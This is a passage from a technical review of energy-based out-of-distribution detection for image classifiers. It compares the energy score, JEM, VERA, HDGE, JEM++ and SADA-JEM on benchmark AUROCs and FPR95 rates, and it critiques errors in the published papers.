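| LSUN, cropped | 30.8% | 8.3% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.2% | 27.6% | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Average | 51.0% | 33.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |

The paper's headline result is the 18-percentage-point drop in average FPR95. The average AUROC rises by only one point, and AUROC falls on textures and house numbers.

One detector can have a better FPR95 but a worse AUROC than another if their ROC curves cross, because FPR95 depends on a single, lenient threshold. On SVHN, the energy score accepts fewer house numbers than confidence does at that threshold, but its lower AUROC means it must accept more of them at some stricter thresholds. The energy score therefore suits someone who can tolerate rejecting only a few familiar images, but it may not suit someone who needs to keep out nearly all unfamiliar ones.

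Results with other familiar sets were similarly mixed. For a classifier of house numbers, average FPR95 fell from 22.5% to 13.8%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, it fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, so almost three quarters of the unfamiliar images were still accepted as familiar. When the unfamiliar images came from SVHN, the CIFAR-100 classifier's FPR95 rose slightly, from 84.6% to 85.8%.

Liu and colleagues also compared the energy score with two older detectors on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, had an average FPR95 of 35.7% and an AUROC of 0.911. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class, had 37.1% and 0.933. The energy score had the lowest average FPR95 of the three, and the Mahalanobis detector had the highest AUROC. On textures, the Mahalanobis detector had a much lower FPR95 than the energy score,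 15.0% against 52.8%. But it has settings to tune, sometimes with extra data.

The score also varies a lot between networks. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) repeated the measurement with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and four sets of unfamiliar images. On the hardest of the four, the energy score had an FPR95 of 59.7% (standard error 22.7 points) and an AUROC of 0.828 (standard error 0.105). On the easiest, the AUROC was 0.962 (standard error 0.012). With that much variation, a one-point difference in average AUROC on a single classifier is weak evidence.

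### The comparison with JEM

Liu and colleagues compared their energy score with JEM's density and confidence scores on three datasets. The energy score had AUROCs of 0.91 on SVHN, 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.78 on CelebA. JEM's density had 0.67, 0.67 and 0.75, and its confidence had 0.89, 0.87 and 0.79. The energy score and JEM's density use the same formula, so leaving out the generative term appears to improve the AUROC by 0.24 on SVHN.

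But the two models differ in much more than the generative term. The JEM figures come from the 2019 paper's 28-layer network, which is much wider and has no batch normalisation. Liu and colleagues built on the code and settings of *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which use a 40-layer network of twice the usual width and train it for 100 epochs with dropout, random flips and crops, and a starting learning rate a thousand times JEM's. Their classifier is also more accurate than JEM, at 94.8% against 92.9%. Grathwohl and colleagues note that detection by confidence correlates closely with accuracy, and the same may hold for the energy score.

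The table also leaves out some figures from the 2019 paper. The most important is the plain Wide ResNet's confidence score on SVHN, 0.93, which is higher than the energy score's 0.91. Confidence also scored higher than energy on SVHN with Liu and colleagues' own classifier, 0.919 to 0.910. JEM's approximate mass scores of 0.83, 0.82 and 0.79 are missing too. The figures for Glow and for Du and Mordatch's model are unlabelled confidence scores, so the table lists Du and Mordatch's model at 0.43 on SVHN, although its density scored 0.63.

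The results show only that an ordinary classifier's LSE can detect unfamiliar images about as well as JEM's best score, so a network doesn't need density training for its LSE to be useful. Testing whether the generative term makes the LSE worse would take two networks that differ only in that term.

### Does this energy follow the density?

Liu and colleagues call the energy score "theoretically aligned with the probability density" of the inputs. In one sense this is true by definition, because any classifier's logits define a density. The claim is interesting only if that density resembles the distribution of the training images. To support this, they argue that training with cross-entropy loss lowers the energy of the training images.

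The argument can be checked by treating the logits as free variables. Write p_j for the probability of class j and y for the correct class. A small gradient step of size η on the cross-entropy raises the correct logit by η(1 − p_y) and lowers each other logit by ηp_j. The LSE responds to each logit in proportion to its probability, so to first order it changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{LSE} = \eta\Bigl[p_y(1-p_y) - \sum_{j \neq y} p_j^2\Bigr]$$

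If the correct class is the most probable, no other p_j exceeds p_y. The sum of the squares is then at most p_y times the sum of the other probabilities, which is p_y(1 − p_y), so the bracket can't be negative. It is zero only when all classes are equally likely. The step therefore lowers the energy, as Liu and colleagues say.

For a misclassified image, the step can lower the LSE instead. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, for example, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The LSE rises by 0.12η if the first class is correct and falls by 0.68η if the third is. Most training images are correctly classified for most of training, so the step usually raises the LSE, as Liu and colleagues describe.

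That is far from fitting a density because, as Sustek and colleagues also note, adding any function c(x) to all the logits leaves the label probabilities unchanged. For example, subtracting each image's LSE from its logits gives a classifier with the same predictions and cross-entropy on every image, but its energy is zero everywhere, so its energy score has an AUROC of 0.5. Another choice of c(x) would reverse the original ranking. The loss is the same for all these classifiers, so any agreement between energy and density has to come from the network's design and the optimization path.

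Cross-entropy training also never uses unfamiliar images, and it has no counterpart to JEM's negative samples, which lower the logits away from the data. Because an ordinary classifier shares its weights across all inputs, a step that raises the LSE of a training photograph may raise the LSE of a house number just as much, and nothing in the loss would correct this.

The push shrinks as the classifier becomes sure of the label, and at p_y = 0.99 it is about 0.01η. Photographs of both common and rare kinds receive almost no push once the network classifies them confidently, so the size of the push does not reflect an image's true density.

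The LSE is more naturally read as a measure of how strongly an image triggers the features that the classifier uses to recognise its classes. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) treats it this way, as the overall scale of the logits and a signal of the model's certainty. *AutoCLIP* (2023), which adjusts an image classifier by raising a LogSumExp, borrows the density interpretation from Grathwohl and colleagues but notes that it works best for classifiers whose training included an energy-based loss. Benchmark results also count against the density reading. In *RankOOD* (2026), which compares many detection methods, the energy score on CIFAR-10 classifiers has an average AUROC of 0.876 on near sets and 0.912 on far ones, while the highest logit alone has 0.875 and 0.911. Using only the highest logit drops nine of the ten terms in the sum, which should have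 lowered the AUROC more if the sum mattered because it turns the logits into a density.

The score can also miss unfamiliar images because it depends only on the logits. A 40-layer Wide ResNet of double width summarises an image in 128 features and computes ten logits from them with a linear layer. The features can therefore change in at least 118 independent directions without changing any logit, so an image with very strange features can have an ordinary energy. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2025), in *FEVER OOD*, call the score an effective measure of uncertainty but find theoretical weaknesses in it.

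Liu and colleagues object to confidence because networks can be arbitrarily sure of labels far from the training data, but this doesn't clearly favour energy either. The LSE is never below the highest logit, so wherever that logit grows without limit, the input also passes as familiar under the energy score.

### Fine-tuning with real outliers

Liu and colleagues accept that the gap in energy between familiar and unfamiliar images may be too small in an ordinary classifier. Their remedy is to show the network some unfamiliar images. They add a penalty to the cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.1:

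$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\bigl[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\bigr]$$

The first average is over the training images and penalises energies above the margin m_in. The second is over outliers and penalises energies below m_out. Liu and colleagues used unlabelled photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning runs for ten epochs, with 128 training images and 256 outliers per update, and takes about six minutes on one GPU.

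Fine-tuning lowers average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 33.0% to 3.3% and raises AUROC from 0.919 to 0.989. The classifier's error rate also falls, from 5.2% to just under 5%. Outlier Exposure, the 2018 method that the set-up follows, uses the same outliers but trains the network to spread its label probabilities evenly over the classes for them. Its FPR95 is 8.5% and its AUROC is 0.983. In the comparison with JEM, the fine-tuned network has an AUROC of 0.99 on SVHN, 0.94 on CIFAR-100 and 1.00 on CelebA.

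Detection is harder when CIFAR-100 is the familiar set. Fine-tuning lowers average FPR95 from 73.6% to 47.6%, but the rate on the resized LSUN photographs is still 64.8%, compared with 21.2% for the Mahalanobis detector without fine-tuning.

The penalty serves the same purpose as JEM's generative term, but its negative examples come from a photo collection instead of Langevin chains. It also stops affecting an image once the image is on the right side of its margin, while JEM's push on a negative sample never weakens.

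With outliers as negatives, the network no longer estimates the density of the training images, even in principle. Suppose that the network could assign any energy to any image and that only the penalty mattered. If p(x) is the density of the training images and q(x) that of the outliers, the best energy for an image is

$$E^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\, m_{\text{in}} + q(x)\, m_{\text{out}}}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

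With margins of −23 and −5, an image nine times as likely under p as under q gets an energy of −21.2, and one equally likely under both gets −14. The energy depends only on the ratio p(x)/q(x). This ratio has the advantage over a raw density that it does not change with the coordinates, but it also means that what counts as "unfamiliar" depends on the choice of outliers. If an image is extremely unlikely under both p and q, the ratio may have any value, and the training data contain little information about it.

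The choice of training outliers also affects what the test results show. Zhang and colleagues warn that when the outliers' categories overlap with those of the test images, detection becomes ordinary supervised classification. Liu and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their outliers but left in other pictures of the same kinds of things. CIFAR-100 comes from the same collection as the outliers, so the outliers very likely included many photographs of CIFAR-100 classes. If so, the AUROC of 0.94 on CIFAR-100 partly reflects training on similar images.

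The main text of *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* swaps the candidate values for m_in and m_out, which matters to anyone repeating the fine-tuning. It lists −3, −5 and −7 for m_in, and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for m_out. But the best values in the appendix are −23 on CIFAR-10 and −27 on CIFAR-100 for m_in, and −5 on both for m_out. A plot in the supplement also uses −3, −5 and −7 for m_out.

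The loss confirms this, because with m_in at −5 and m_out at −23 it would not penalise either kind of image for any energy between −23 and −5. The photograph and the house number in Liu and colleagues' example, at −11.19 and −7.11, would both fall in that range, and fine-tuning would not move them apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues' instructions for their code, *energy ood*, repeat the error rates but do not list the margins. Like the formula, an independent implementation, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*, penalises familiar images with energies above m_in and unfamiliar ones with energies below m_out. The loss can therefore create a gap only if m_in is the lower number.

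Even the correct values may not work for another network, because the scale of the energy differs between networks. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of detectors for plant diseases, sets both margins from the energies that its own classifier gives to validation images. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies, which would avoid part of this problem. They found two separate margins easier to train, because with a single margin the difference stayed stable during training but the energies drifted.

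### The energy score on benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The energy score is still widely used, often as part of another method. For example, *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses it to sort unlabelled images into familiar and unfamiliar ones for further training. As a detector on its own, its performance is now average. *RankOOD* (2026), whose method is based on the order in which a classifier ranks the classes, compares 35 earlier methods on the OpenOOD benchmark. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, and LogitNorm fixes the length of the logit vector during training.

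| Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | False positives, near | False positives, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.880 | 0.907 | 48.2% | 31.7% |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 61.3% | 41.7% |
| Highest logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 61.3% | 41.7% |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| LogitNorm | 0.923 | 0.967 | 29.3% | 13.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 19.8% | 13.1% |

Among the 22 methods that work on an already trained classifier, the energy score ranks eighth by AUROC on near sets and sixth on far sets. It does slightly better than confidence on far sets and slightly worse on near sets. It does somewhat better when there are more classes. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, it beats confidence by 0.6 points on near sets and 2.0 points on far sets.

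The false positive rates seem to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found a rate 18 points lower for energy than for confidence, while in this table it is 10 to 13 points higher. This is probably because OpenOOD sets the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, whereas Liu and colleagues set it to accept 95% of familiar ones. These thresholds are at opposite ends of the ROC curve, and if the curves for energy and confidence cross, as they do on SVHN, each score can do better at one end. The networks also differ, which may explain some of the reversal.

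How the classifier is trained makes more difference than which of these scores is used. Training with RankOOD's loss instead of cross-entropy raised AUROC by at least 1.5 points for confidence, energy and the highest logit. Outlier Exposure has the best near-set result in the table, although *RankOOD* cautions that it favours outliers like those used in its training. Zhang and colleagues concluded from the benchmark that no method is best on every dataset.

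Chen and Ding presented a recent successor, DEBO, at the computer vision conference CVPR in *Dual Energy-Based Model with Open-World Uncertainty Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). DEBO addresses the reliance on energy values estimated from data, which also makes Liu and colleagues' margins awkward to set. It gives one classifier two groups of outputs. One group classifies familiar images, and the other captures what Chen and Ding call open-world information and estimates uncertainty. They train both groups with a single energy-based objective, which, according to their analysis, leads to low energy and high confidence on familiar images and to high energy and low confidence on unfamiliar ones. They report state-of-the-art detection, with classification accuracy comparable to other methods. Neither DEBO nor JEM is among the 35 methods in *RankOOD*'s comparison.

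## Cheaper and steadier ways to train the joint model (2020 to 2023)

Liu and colleagues dropped JEM's generative term partly because training with it was slow and unstable. Between 2020 and 2023, other groups kept the term and changed how they trained it. Some replaced the SGLD chains with a second network or with real images, and others fixed problems with the chains. By 2022, the joint model was almost as accurate as an ordinary classifier, its FID had fallen from 38 to 9, and its density score could detect unfamiliar images better than its confidence score. It is less clear which of the changes improved detection.

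### VERA: a generator instead of chains

Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No MCMC for me*, trained a second network, a generator, to supply the negative samples. Their method, VERA, rests on an identity for the normalising constant:

$$\log Z = \max_q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\mathrm{LSE}(f(x))] + H(q) \right\}$$

Here q is any distribution over images and H(q) is its entropy. For any q, the expression in braces equals log Z minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the model's density, so it is largest when q is the model's own distribution. For example, if there are only three possible images, with energies of 1, 2 and 0, a generator that always produces the third gives a value of 0, and one that produces all three equally often gives 0.10. Only the model's own probabilities give the maximum, log Z, which is 0.41. Without the entropy term, always producing the third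 image would be optimal.

The generator turns a random code into an image and adds a little Gaussian noise. Each update trains the joint model to give real images a higher LSE and generated images a lower one. It also trains the generator to produce images with high LSE while keeping the entropy of its output high. One pass through the generator replaces the 20 sequential SGLD steps.

The gradient of the entropy is difficult to compute because it depends on every code that could have produced a given image. An earlier method sampled those codes with 28 sequential gradient computations per update, which would have reintroduced the slow chains. VERA instead draws 20 codes near the one that produced the image and weights each by how likely it is to have produced that image. On CIFAR-10 the weights were so uneven that the 20 codes were equivalent to only 1.32 independent ones, but Grathwohl and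 colleagues considered this enough to guide training.

The generator never quite reaches the maximum, so VERA underestimates log Z and overestimates the likelihood. Training can therefore raise the estimate without raising the likelihood itself. To check for this, the team trained a small normalizing flow, whose exact likelihood can be computed, on handwritten digits. The average log-likelihood was −791 with ordinary maximum likelihood, −1,138 with VERA, and −4,207 with persistent Langevin chains, the method behind JEM's replay buffer. The chains' images looked like digits, but exact samples from the flow trained with them did not. This is direct evidence for the concern of Nijkamp and colleagues that negative samples can look good even when the model's density is bad.

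The flow experiment used the entropy term at full strength, but on CIFAR-10 this made the generator produce only noise, so Grathwohl and colleagues reduced the term's weight to 0.0001. They show that this is equivalent to multiplying the LSE by 10,000. They also calculate that JEM's SGLD settings are equivalent to multiplying it by 20,000, which corresponds to the temperature of 0.00005. VERA therefore avoids the SGLD chains but has nearly the same mismatch as JEM between the temperatures of the classifier and the density.

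VERA models never diverged over 200 epochs, even without the Gaussian noise that JEM adds to real images. They trained 2.8 times faster than the official JEM code at its default settings. Finishing a JEM training run required quadrupling the number of sampling steps.

VERA's results depended heavily on the weight of the label term. With equal weights, it reached 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an FID of 27.5. With a label weight of 100, accuracy rose to 93.2% and FID worsened to 30.5. The original JEM had slightly lower accuracy, at 92.9%, and a clearly worse FID of 38.4. VERA's advantage was larger on data other than images. With ten labelled examples per class, it classified particle-collision data with 88.3% accuracy, against 81.2% for a purely supervised network and 54.2% for JEM. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%.

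VERA's density detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.83 and CIFAR-100 with 0.73, both better than JEM's 0.67. On CelebA it scored 0.33, which means that a face received a higher density than a CIFAR-10 photograph in two thirds of pairs. Grathwohl and colleagues wondered whether sampling chains help detection in a way that a generator does not, but left the question open. In *Learning Energy-based Model via Dual-MCMC Teaching*, Cui and Han (2023) argue that samples taken directly from a generator are less accurate than those from chains, which explore the energy in finer detail. Their energy model, which is trained without labels, uses the generator only to choose where the chains start.

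### Score matching: fitting slopes without samples

Score matching needs neither chains nor a generator. The score is the gradient of the log density with respect to the image, s(x) = −∇ₓE(x), and it doesn't contain Z. The aim is to make the model's score match that of the data. The data's score is unknown, but Hyvärinen showed in 2005 that integration by parts removes it from the loss, leaving

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla_x s(x)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|s(x)\|^2\right]$$

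The first part of the loss makes the density curve downwards around the training examples, and the second makes it flat at the examples themselves. For a single pixel with energy hx²/2 and data with mean zero and variance v, the loss is −h + h²v/2. It is lowest at h = 1/v, where the model is a Gaussian with the same variance as the data.

Computing the trace takes 3,072 extra backward passes for a 3,072-dimensional image. Sliced score matching replaces the trace with vᵀ(∇ₓs)v for a random direction v. The average of this quantity over v equals the trace, and computing it takes about one extra pass. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021) compared training methods and used this version to train both label-free energy models and JEMs.

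This loss is poorly suited to standard classifiers. Grathwohl and colleagues note that most score-matching methods can't handle ReLU, the activation function in a Wide ResNet. For a JEM, the problem follows from the curvature of the LSE. A ReLU network without normalisation is linear within each of many regions of image space. The LSE of linear functions can only curve upwards, so the trace is never negative and J never falls below zero. A network that gives every image the same LSE reaches zero. The downward bends that a good density needs would lie on the boundaries between regions, where the second derivative doesn't exist. A ReLU-based JEM with no density information would therefore minimise the loss. Using a smooth activation function avoids this problem.

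The loss also averages over training images only, so it fixes the slopes there but has no term that raises the energy of an unfamiliar image, such as a house number. In the 2019 JEM paper, Grathwohl and colleagues had a different doubt: the image models that had made score matching popular again output the slope instead of a density, so it was unclear how to use them for detection. In the experiment with handwritten digits, sliced score matching reached a log-likelihood of −2,039, which was better than persistent chains but much worse than VERA.

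### HDGE: real images as negatives

Liu and Abbeel (2020), in *Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Training via Contrastive Learning*, used training images as negatives. Their model, HDGE, adds a contrastive term to the cross-entropy:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(f(x)[y])}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(f(x_i)[y])}$$

For a photograph of a truck, this term is small if the truck logit is high compared with those of K other training images. A queue of stored outputs makes K = 65,536 practical. Liu and Abbeel present the sum as an approximation of the integral over all images. They call it crude and rely on experiments to justify it.

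Even an ideal HDGE, whose network could output any logits, would not estimate density, because it would give all familiar images the same energy, however common or rare they are. Its contrastive term is lowest when f(x)[y] equals log p(x|y) − log p(x) plus a constant for each class. If the classes are equally common, this is log p(y|x) plus a constant, and the cross-entropy makes the constant the same for every class. An image's label probabilities add up to one, so its LSE, which determines its energy, equals that constant.

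This may help detection, because a single threshold works less well when densities vary widely among familiar images. In the original JEM, for example, cars on white backgrounds had much higher densities than animals in front of foliage. HDGE's objective removes this spread, although it has no term for images from other sources. The published pseudocode weakens the argument, because it normalises each image's logits before comparing them, either by dividing by the length of the logit vector or by applying a softmax. With softmax, adding a constant to all the logits of one image changes neither loss term, so training constrains the LSE no more than it does in an ordinary classifier.

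HDGE reached 96.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.9% on CIFAR-100, each about one point above ordinary training. The detection tests left out batch normalisation, and without it HDGE reached 94.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for the plain network. HDGE needs no sampling, and Liu and Abbeel report no numerical instability. To generate images, they had to add JEM's generative term, with its SGLD chains, and the combination had an FID of 37.6. They suspect that the contrastive term learns to separate categories instead of estimating density, which fits the derivation above.

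The detection results were the best of any joint model up to that point, with AUROCs of 0.96 on SVHN, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.80 on CelebA. With fewer negatives (K = 64), the AUROCs were lower, at 0.89, 0.84 and 0.62. By contrast, increasing JEM's batch from 64 to 256 samples raised its AUROC by at most 0.03 on these datasets.

Sustek and colleagues arrived at a similar loss while trying to stop training from diverging. Their sum includes the current batch of real images and a few SGLD samples, and each negative is pushed down in proportion to its share of the sum. If the real truck has a truck logit of 10 and a failed sample has −5, the sample's share is about 0.0000003, so it barely affects the weights, whereas in JEM it could destabilize them. Training did not diverge, and accuracy was higher than the original JEM's. A variant with no generated samples classified equally well or slightly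 better, so the gain in accuracy came from the form of the loss and not from learning to generate images.

### Sentences against noise

SGLD changes an image's pixel values in small steps, which is impossible for text. In *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021), He, Xiong and colleagues therefore trained the density part by noise-contrastive estimation, in which the network learns to tell real sentences from artificial ones. They did this while fine-tuning RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, on the language tasks of the GLUE benchmark.

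With K artificial sentences for each real one, usually eight, the extra loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\log(1 + K e^{E(x)})\right] + K\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\left[\log\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{K} e^{-E(x)}\right)\right]$$

The best possible energy is −log(p(x)/q(x)), where p is the distribution of real sentences and q is the distribution of the noise. As in the fine-tuning with outliers by Liu and colleagues, the network learns a ratio of densities, so which inputs get high energy depends on the negatives used in training.

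The quality of the negatives mattered here too. When GPT-2, a language model, generated whole sentences, the encoder distinguished them from real ones so easily that training had little effect. He and colleagues then masked 40% of a real sentence and had GPT-2 complete it, which gave harder negatives.

One study compared three energies: a separate output, the usual negative log-sum-exp (LSE) of the logits, and the negative of the highest logit. Averaged over the test sets, the LSE version lowered the calibration error from 0.102 to 0.063 without reducing the average task score. Temperature scaling, which divides a finished classifier's logits by a fitted constant, gave an error of 0.072 when the constant was fitted on separate labelled data.

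He and colleagues suggest that the network makes less confident predictions on inputs it scores as unusual. Sentences with higher energy got less certain labels on a task about the sentiment of film reviews, but not on one about matching questions to answers. The main experiments measured accuracy and calibration, so they are not evidence about detecting unfamiliar text.

### JEM++: repairing the chains

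Yang and Ji's method, JEM++, keeps SGLD but makes four changes to it and to the network around it. It limits each component of the gradient to between −1 and 1 to prevent the extreme pixel values of diverging runs. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and with their step size, no pixel can move by more than 0.1 in one step.

The second change reduces the computation needed for each step. The gradient with respect to the pixels is the product of the gradient at the first layer's output and the effect of the pixels on that output. JEM++ computes the first factor, which takes more computation, once and reuses it for five small steps, recomputing only the second. Ten full passes through the network therefore give 50 steps. The drawback is that the reused factor is slightly out of date after the first of the five steps.

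Third, where JEM restarts chains from noise, Yang and Ji restart them from a rough imitation of the data. They fit a Gaussian to the pixel values of each class's training images and draw the starting image from it. These starting images have statistics similar to those of real ones, which makes it possible to restore batch normalisation, the fourth change. When chains started from noise, a network with batch normalisation neither classified well nor generated realistic images. Batch normalisation in turn allowed plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand times JEM's.

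| Full passes per update | Accuracy | FID | Speed relative to JEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 37.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 93.5% | 37.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 94.1% | 38.0 | 0.9 |

Training with 20 passes did not diverge. The JEM++ paper describes training with five passes as highly stable, but a later paper by the same two researchers and a colleague reports that it regularly diverged.

In separate tests with ten passes, removing the limit on the gradient lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 92.9%, and removing batch normalisation lowered it to 91.1%. Starting from noise without batch normalisation lowered it to 88.6%, and that run diverged at epoch 28. Its FID was still better than the full method's (35.1 against 37.1), so the changes improved accuracy and stability but not image quality.

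### SADA-JEM: flatter minima and unaltered images

Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, plotted how the average energy of training images changes when the weights move slightly. For JEM it changed extremely sharply. Sharp optima often generalise badly, so they trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. SAM first takes a step in the direction that makes the loss worse,

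$$\hat{\epsilon} = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|}$$

with ρ = 0.2, then computes the gradient at θ + ε̂ and applies it to the original weights θ. This doubles the cost of updating the weights, but the sampling steps still dominate the total.

SADA-JEM also restricts data augmentation to the label term and trains the generative term on unaltered images. Classifiers usually train on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image, with padding at the edges, because these changes don't affect the label. JEM and JEM++ used these copies in the generative term as well, so they fitted the density of altered photographs, and their generated images showed traces of cropping and padding.

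With five SGLD steps, SADA-JEM reached 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an FID of 9.4. With 20 steps, its accuracy was 96.1%, almost the same as the 96.2% of an ordinary classifier. But SAM also improves ordinary classifiers, and one trained with it reached 97.2%. Compared with that fairer baseline, the generative term lowers accuracy by 1.1 to 1.7 points. The gap was much larger on CIFAR-100, where SADA-JEM reached 75.0% to 77.3% and the classifier reached 83.4%.

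In the ablation with ten steps, most of the improvement in image quality came from removing augmentation from the generative term of JEM++, which lowered FID from 37.1 to 12.9 and left accuracy practically unchanged. Adding SAM then raised accuracy from 93.6% to 96.0% and lowered FID to 11.4. This second comparison may overstate SAM's benefit, because only the full method was stable enough for a better learning-rate schedule.

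The listed settings also set the SGLD noise to zero. Without noise, a chain only moves downhill in energy from its random starting point, so it does not sample from exp(−E/T) at any temperature T above zero. SADA-JEM generates much better images than the original JEM, but there is even less reason to interpret its LSE as a log density.

### Detection results side by side

The table lists AUROCs for the LSE of models trained on CIFAR-10. The last column marks the figures that later papers on joint models copied rather than remeasured. The plain classifiers have no generative term.

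| Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | FID | Copied into |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, 40 layers | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 | none | SADA-JEM paper |
| Plain classifier, 28 layers, no batch normalisation | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 | none | not copied |
| JEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 38.4 | HDGE, VERA, JEM++ and SADA-JEM papers |
| HDGE | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.80 | none | VERA paper |
| VERA | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 27.5 or 30.5 | SADA-JEM paper |
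| JEM++, 5 passes | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 37.9 | not copied |
| JEM++, 10 passes | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 37.1 | not copied |
| JEM++, 20 passes | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 38.0 | SADA-JEM paper, with CelebA as 0.80 |
| SADA-JEM, 5 steps | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 9.4 | not copied |
| SADA-JEM, 10 steps | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 11.4 | not copied |
| SADA-JEM, 20 steps | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 13.1 | not copied |

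VERA has two FIDs because Grathwohl and colleagues tried two label weights, and they don't specify which weight produced the AUROCs. Papers have reused the numbers in JEM's row since 2019, so every claim to beat JEM at detection relies on the same few JEM runs.

Copying also introduced errors. The JEM++ paper gives 0.89 for CelebA with 20 passes, but the SADA-JEM paper, which shares two authors with it, gives the same result as 0.80. The VERA paper swaps Glow's results for CIFAR-100 and for blends of CIFAR-10 images. It also lists the FID of 37.6 under HDGE, although that figure is for HDGE combined with JEM.

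On SVHN and CIFAR-100, the two plain classifiers differ more than any two joint models in the table. Both were trained only with labels and scored with the same formula, yet one is close to the best joint models and the other is slightly worse than guessing. On SVHN, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91, while Liu and Abbeel report 0.46. Liu and Abbeel credit their baselines to the 2019 JEM paper, but its results table has no such row. JEM uses a 28-layer network without batch normalisation. If 0.46 is right for a plain classifier with that architecture, JEM's generative term raised the AUROC on SVHN by about 0.2. Compared with the 40-layer network that scored 0.91, the same term appears to lower it by about the same amount.

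SADA-JEM's density score is also better than its confidence score, at least with 20 steps. Its density had AUROCs of 0.98 on SVHN, 0.92 on CIFAR-100 and 0.95 on CelebA, compared with 0.96, 0.91 and 0.84 for its confidence. In the original JEM, confidence had the higher AUROC on all three.

### Did augmentation spoil the density?

Yang and colleagues observed that JEM and JEM++ detect unfamiliar images worse than the 40-layer network they used as a standard classifier. They think augmentation is the likely cause, because fitting altered images spreads the density over a wider range and makes unfamiliar images harder to separate. As support, they point out that VERA, SADA-JEM and ImCD, which don't use augmentation, do better. ImCD, a label-free energy model, has AUROCs of 0.91 on SVHN and 0.83 on CIFAR-100.

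The mechanism is plausible, since the padding in JEM's generated images shows that the model learned the alterations. But the comparison supports it only loosely. VERA scores slightly lower than JEM++ on SVHN (0.83 against 0.85) and far lower than both JEM and JEM++ on CelebA. Grathwohl and colleagues report training VERA without added Gaussian noise, but they don't mention flips or crops in their image experiments. The comparison also omits HDGE, which had the best results before SADA-JEM and whose pseudocode allows augmentation.

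The JEM++ results are the strongest reason to doubt that augmentation explains the gain in detection. With the same augmentation, AUROC fell from 0.89 with five passes to 0.63 with ten on SVHN, and from 0.81 to 0.64 on CIFAR-100. The gain from JEM++ with 20 passes to SADA-JEM with five steps was 0.06 on SVHN and 0.22 on CIFAR-100. Some other factor, possibly just chance differences between runs, can therefore change detection by as much as the gain credited to augmentation.

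No experiment in these papers isolates the effect of augmentation on detection. SADA-JEM differs from JEM++ in augmentation, SAM, the learning-rate schedule and the sampling steps, and any of these could have improved detection. Yang and colleagues trained a JEM++ without augmentation for their ablation, and measuring its AUROC would be enough to test the effect, but they reported only its accuracy and FID.

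### Better images and better detection

SADA-JEM is far better than the original JEM at both generating images and detecting unfamiliar ones, but the other results don't show the two abilities improving together. They should improve together if the density score works because the model has learned what its training images look like.

VERA generated better images than JEM but had a lower average AUROC over the three sets (0.63 against 0.70). The three versions of JEM++ had FIDs within one point of each other, but their AUROCs on SVHN ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, and the version with the best FID was the worst detector on all three sets. HDGE has no reported FID on its own and needed JEM's generative term to produce good images. Even without that term, it detected unfamiliar images better than every version of JEM++ on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

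Within SADA-JEM, detection of unfamiliar inputs even improved as the quality of generated images worsened. As the number of sampling steps rose from 5 to 20, FID worsened from 9.4 to 13.1, while the AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.98 on SVHN and from 0.82 to 0.95 on CelebA. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 95.5% to 96.1%, but robustness to adversarial attacks fell.

Yang and colleagues use an idea from earlier work to explain the loss of robustness, and the same idea could also explain the gain in detection. Longer chains reach lower energies and end closer to real images. Training then has to raise the energy very near the data, which leaves a sharper dip around the real photographs. A small adversarial change can push an image out of a narrow dip, and an unfamiliar photograph is less likely to fall into one. The steps that Du and Mordatch blamed for oversaturated images may therefore help detection,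 because they produce negatives that are harder for the model to tell from the data.

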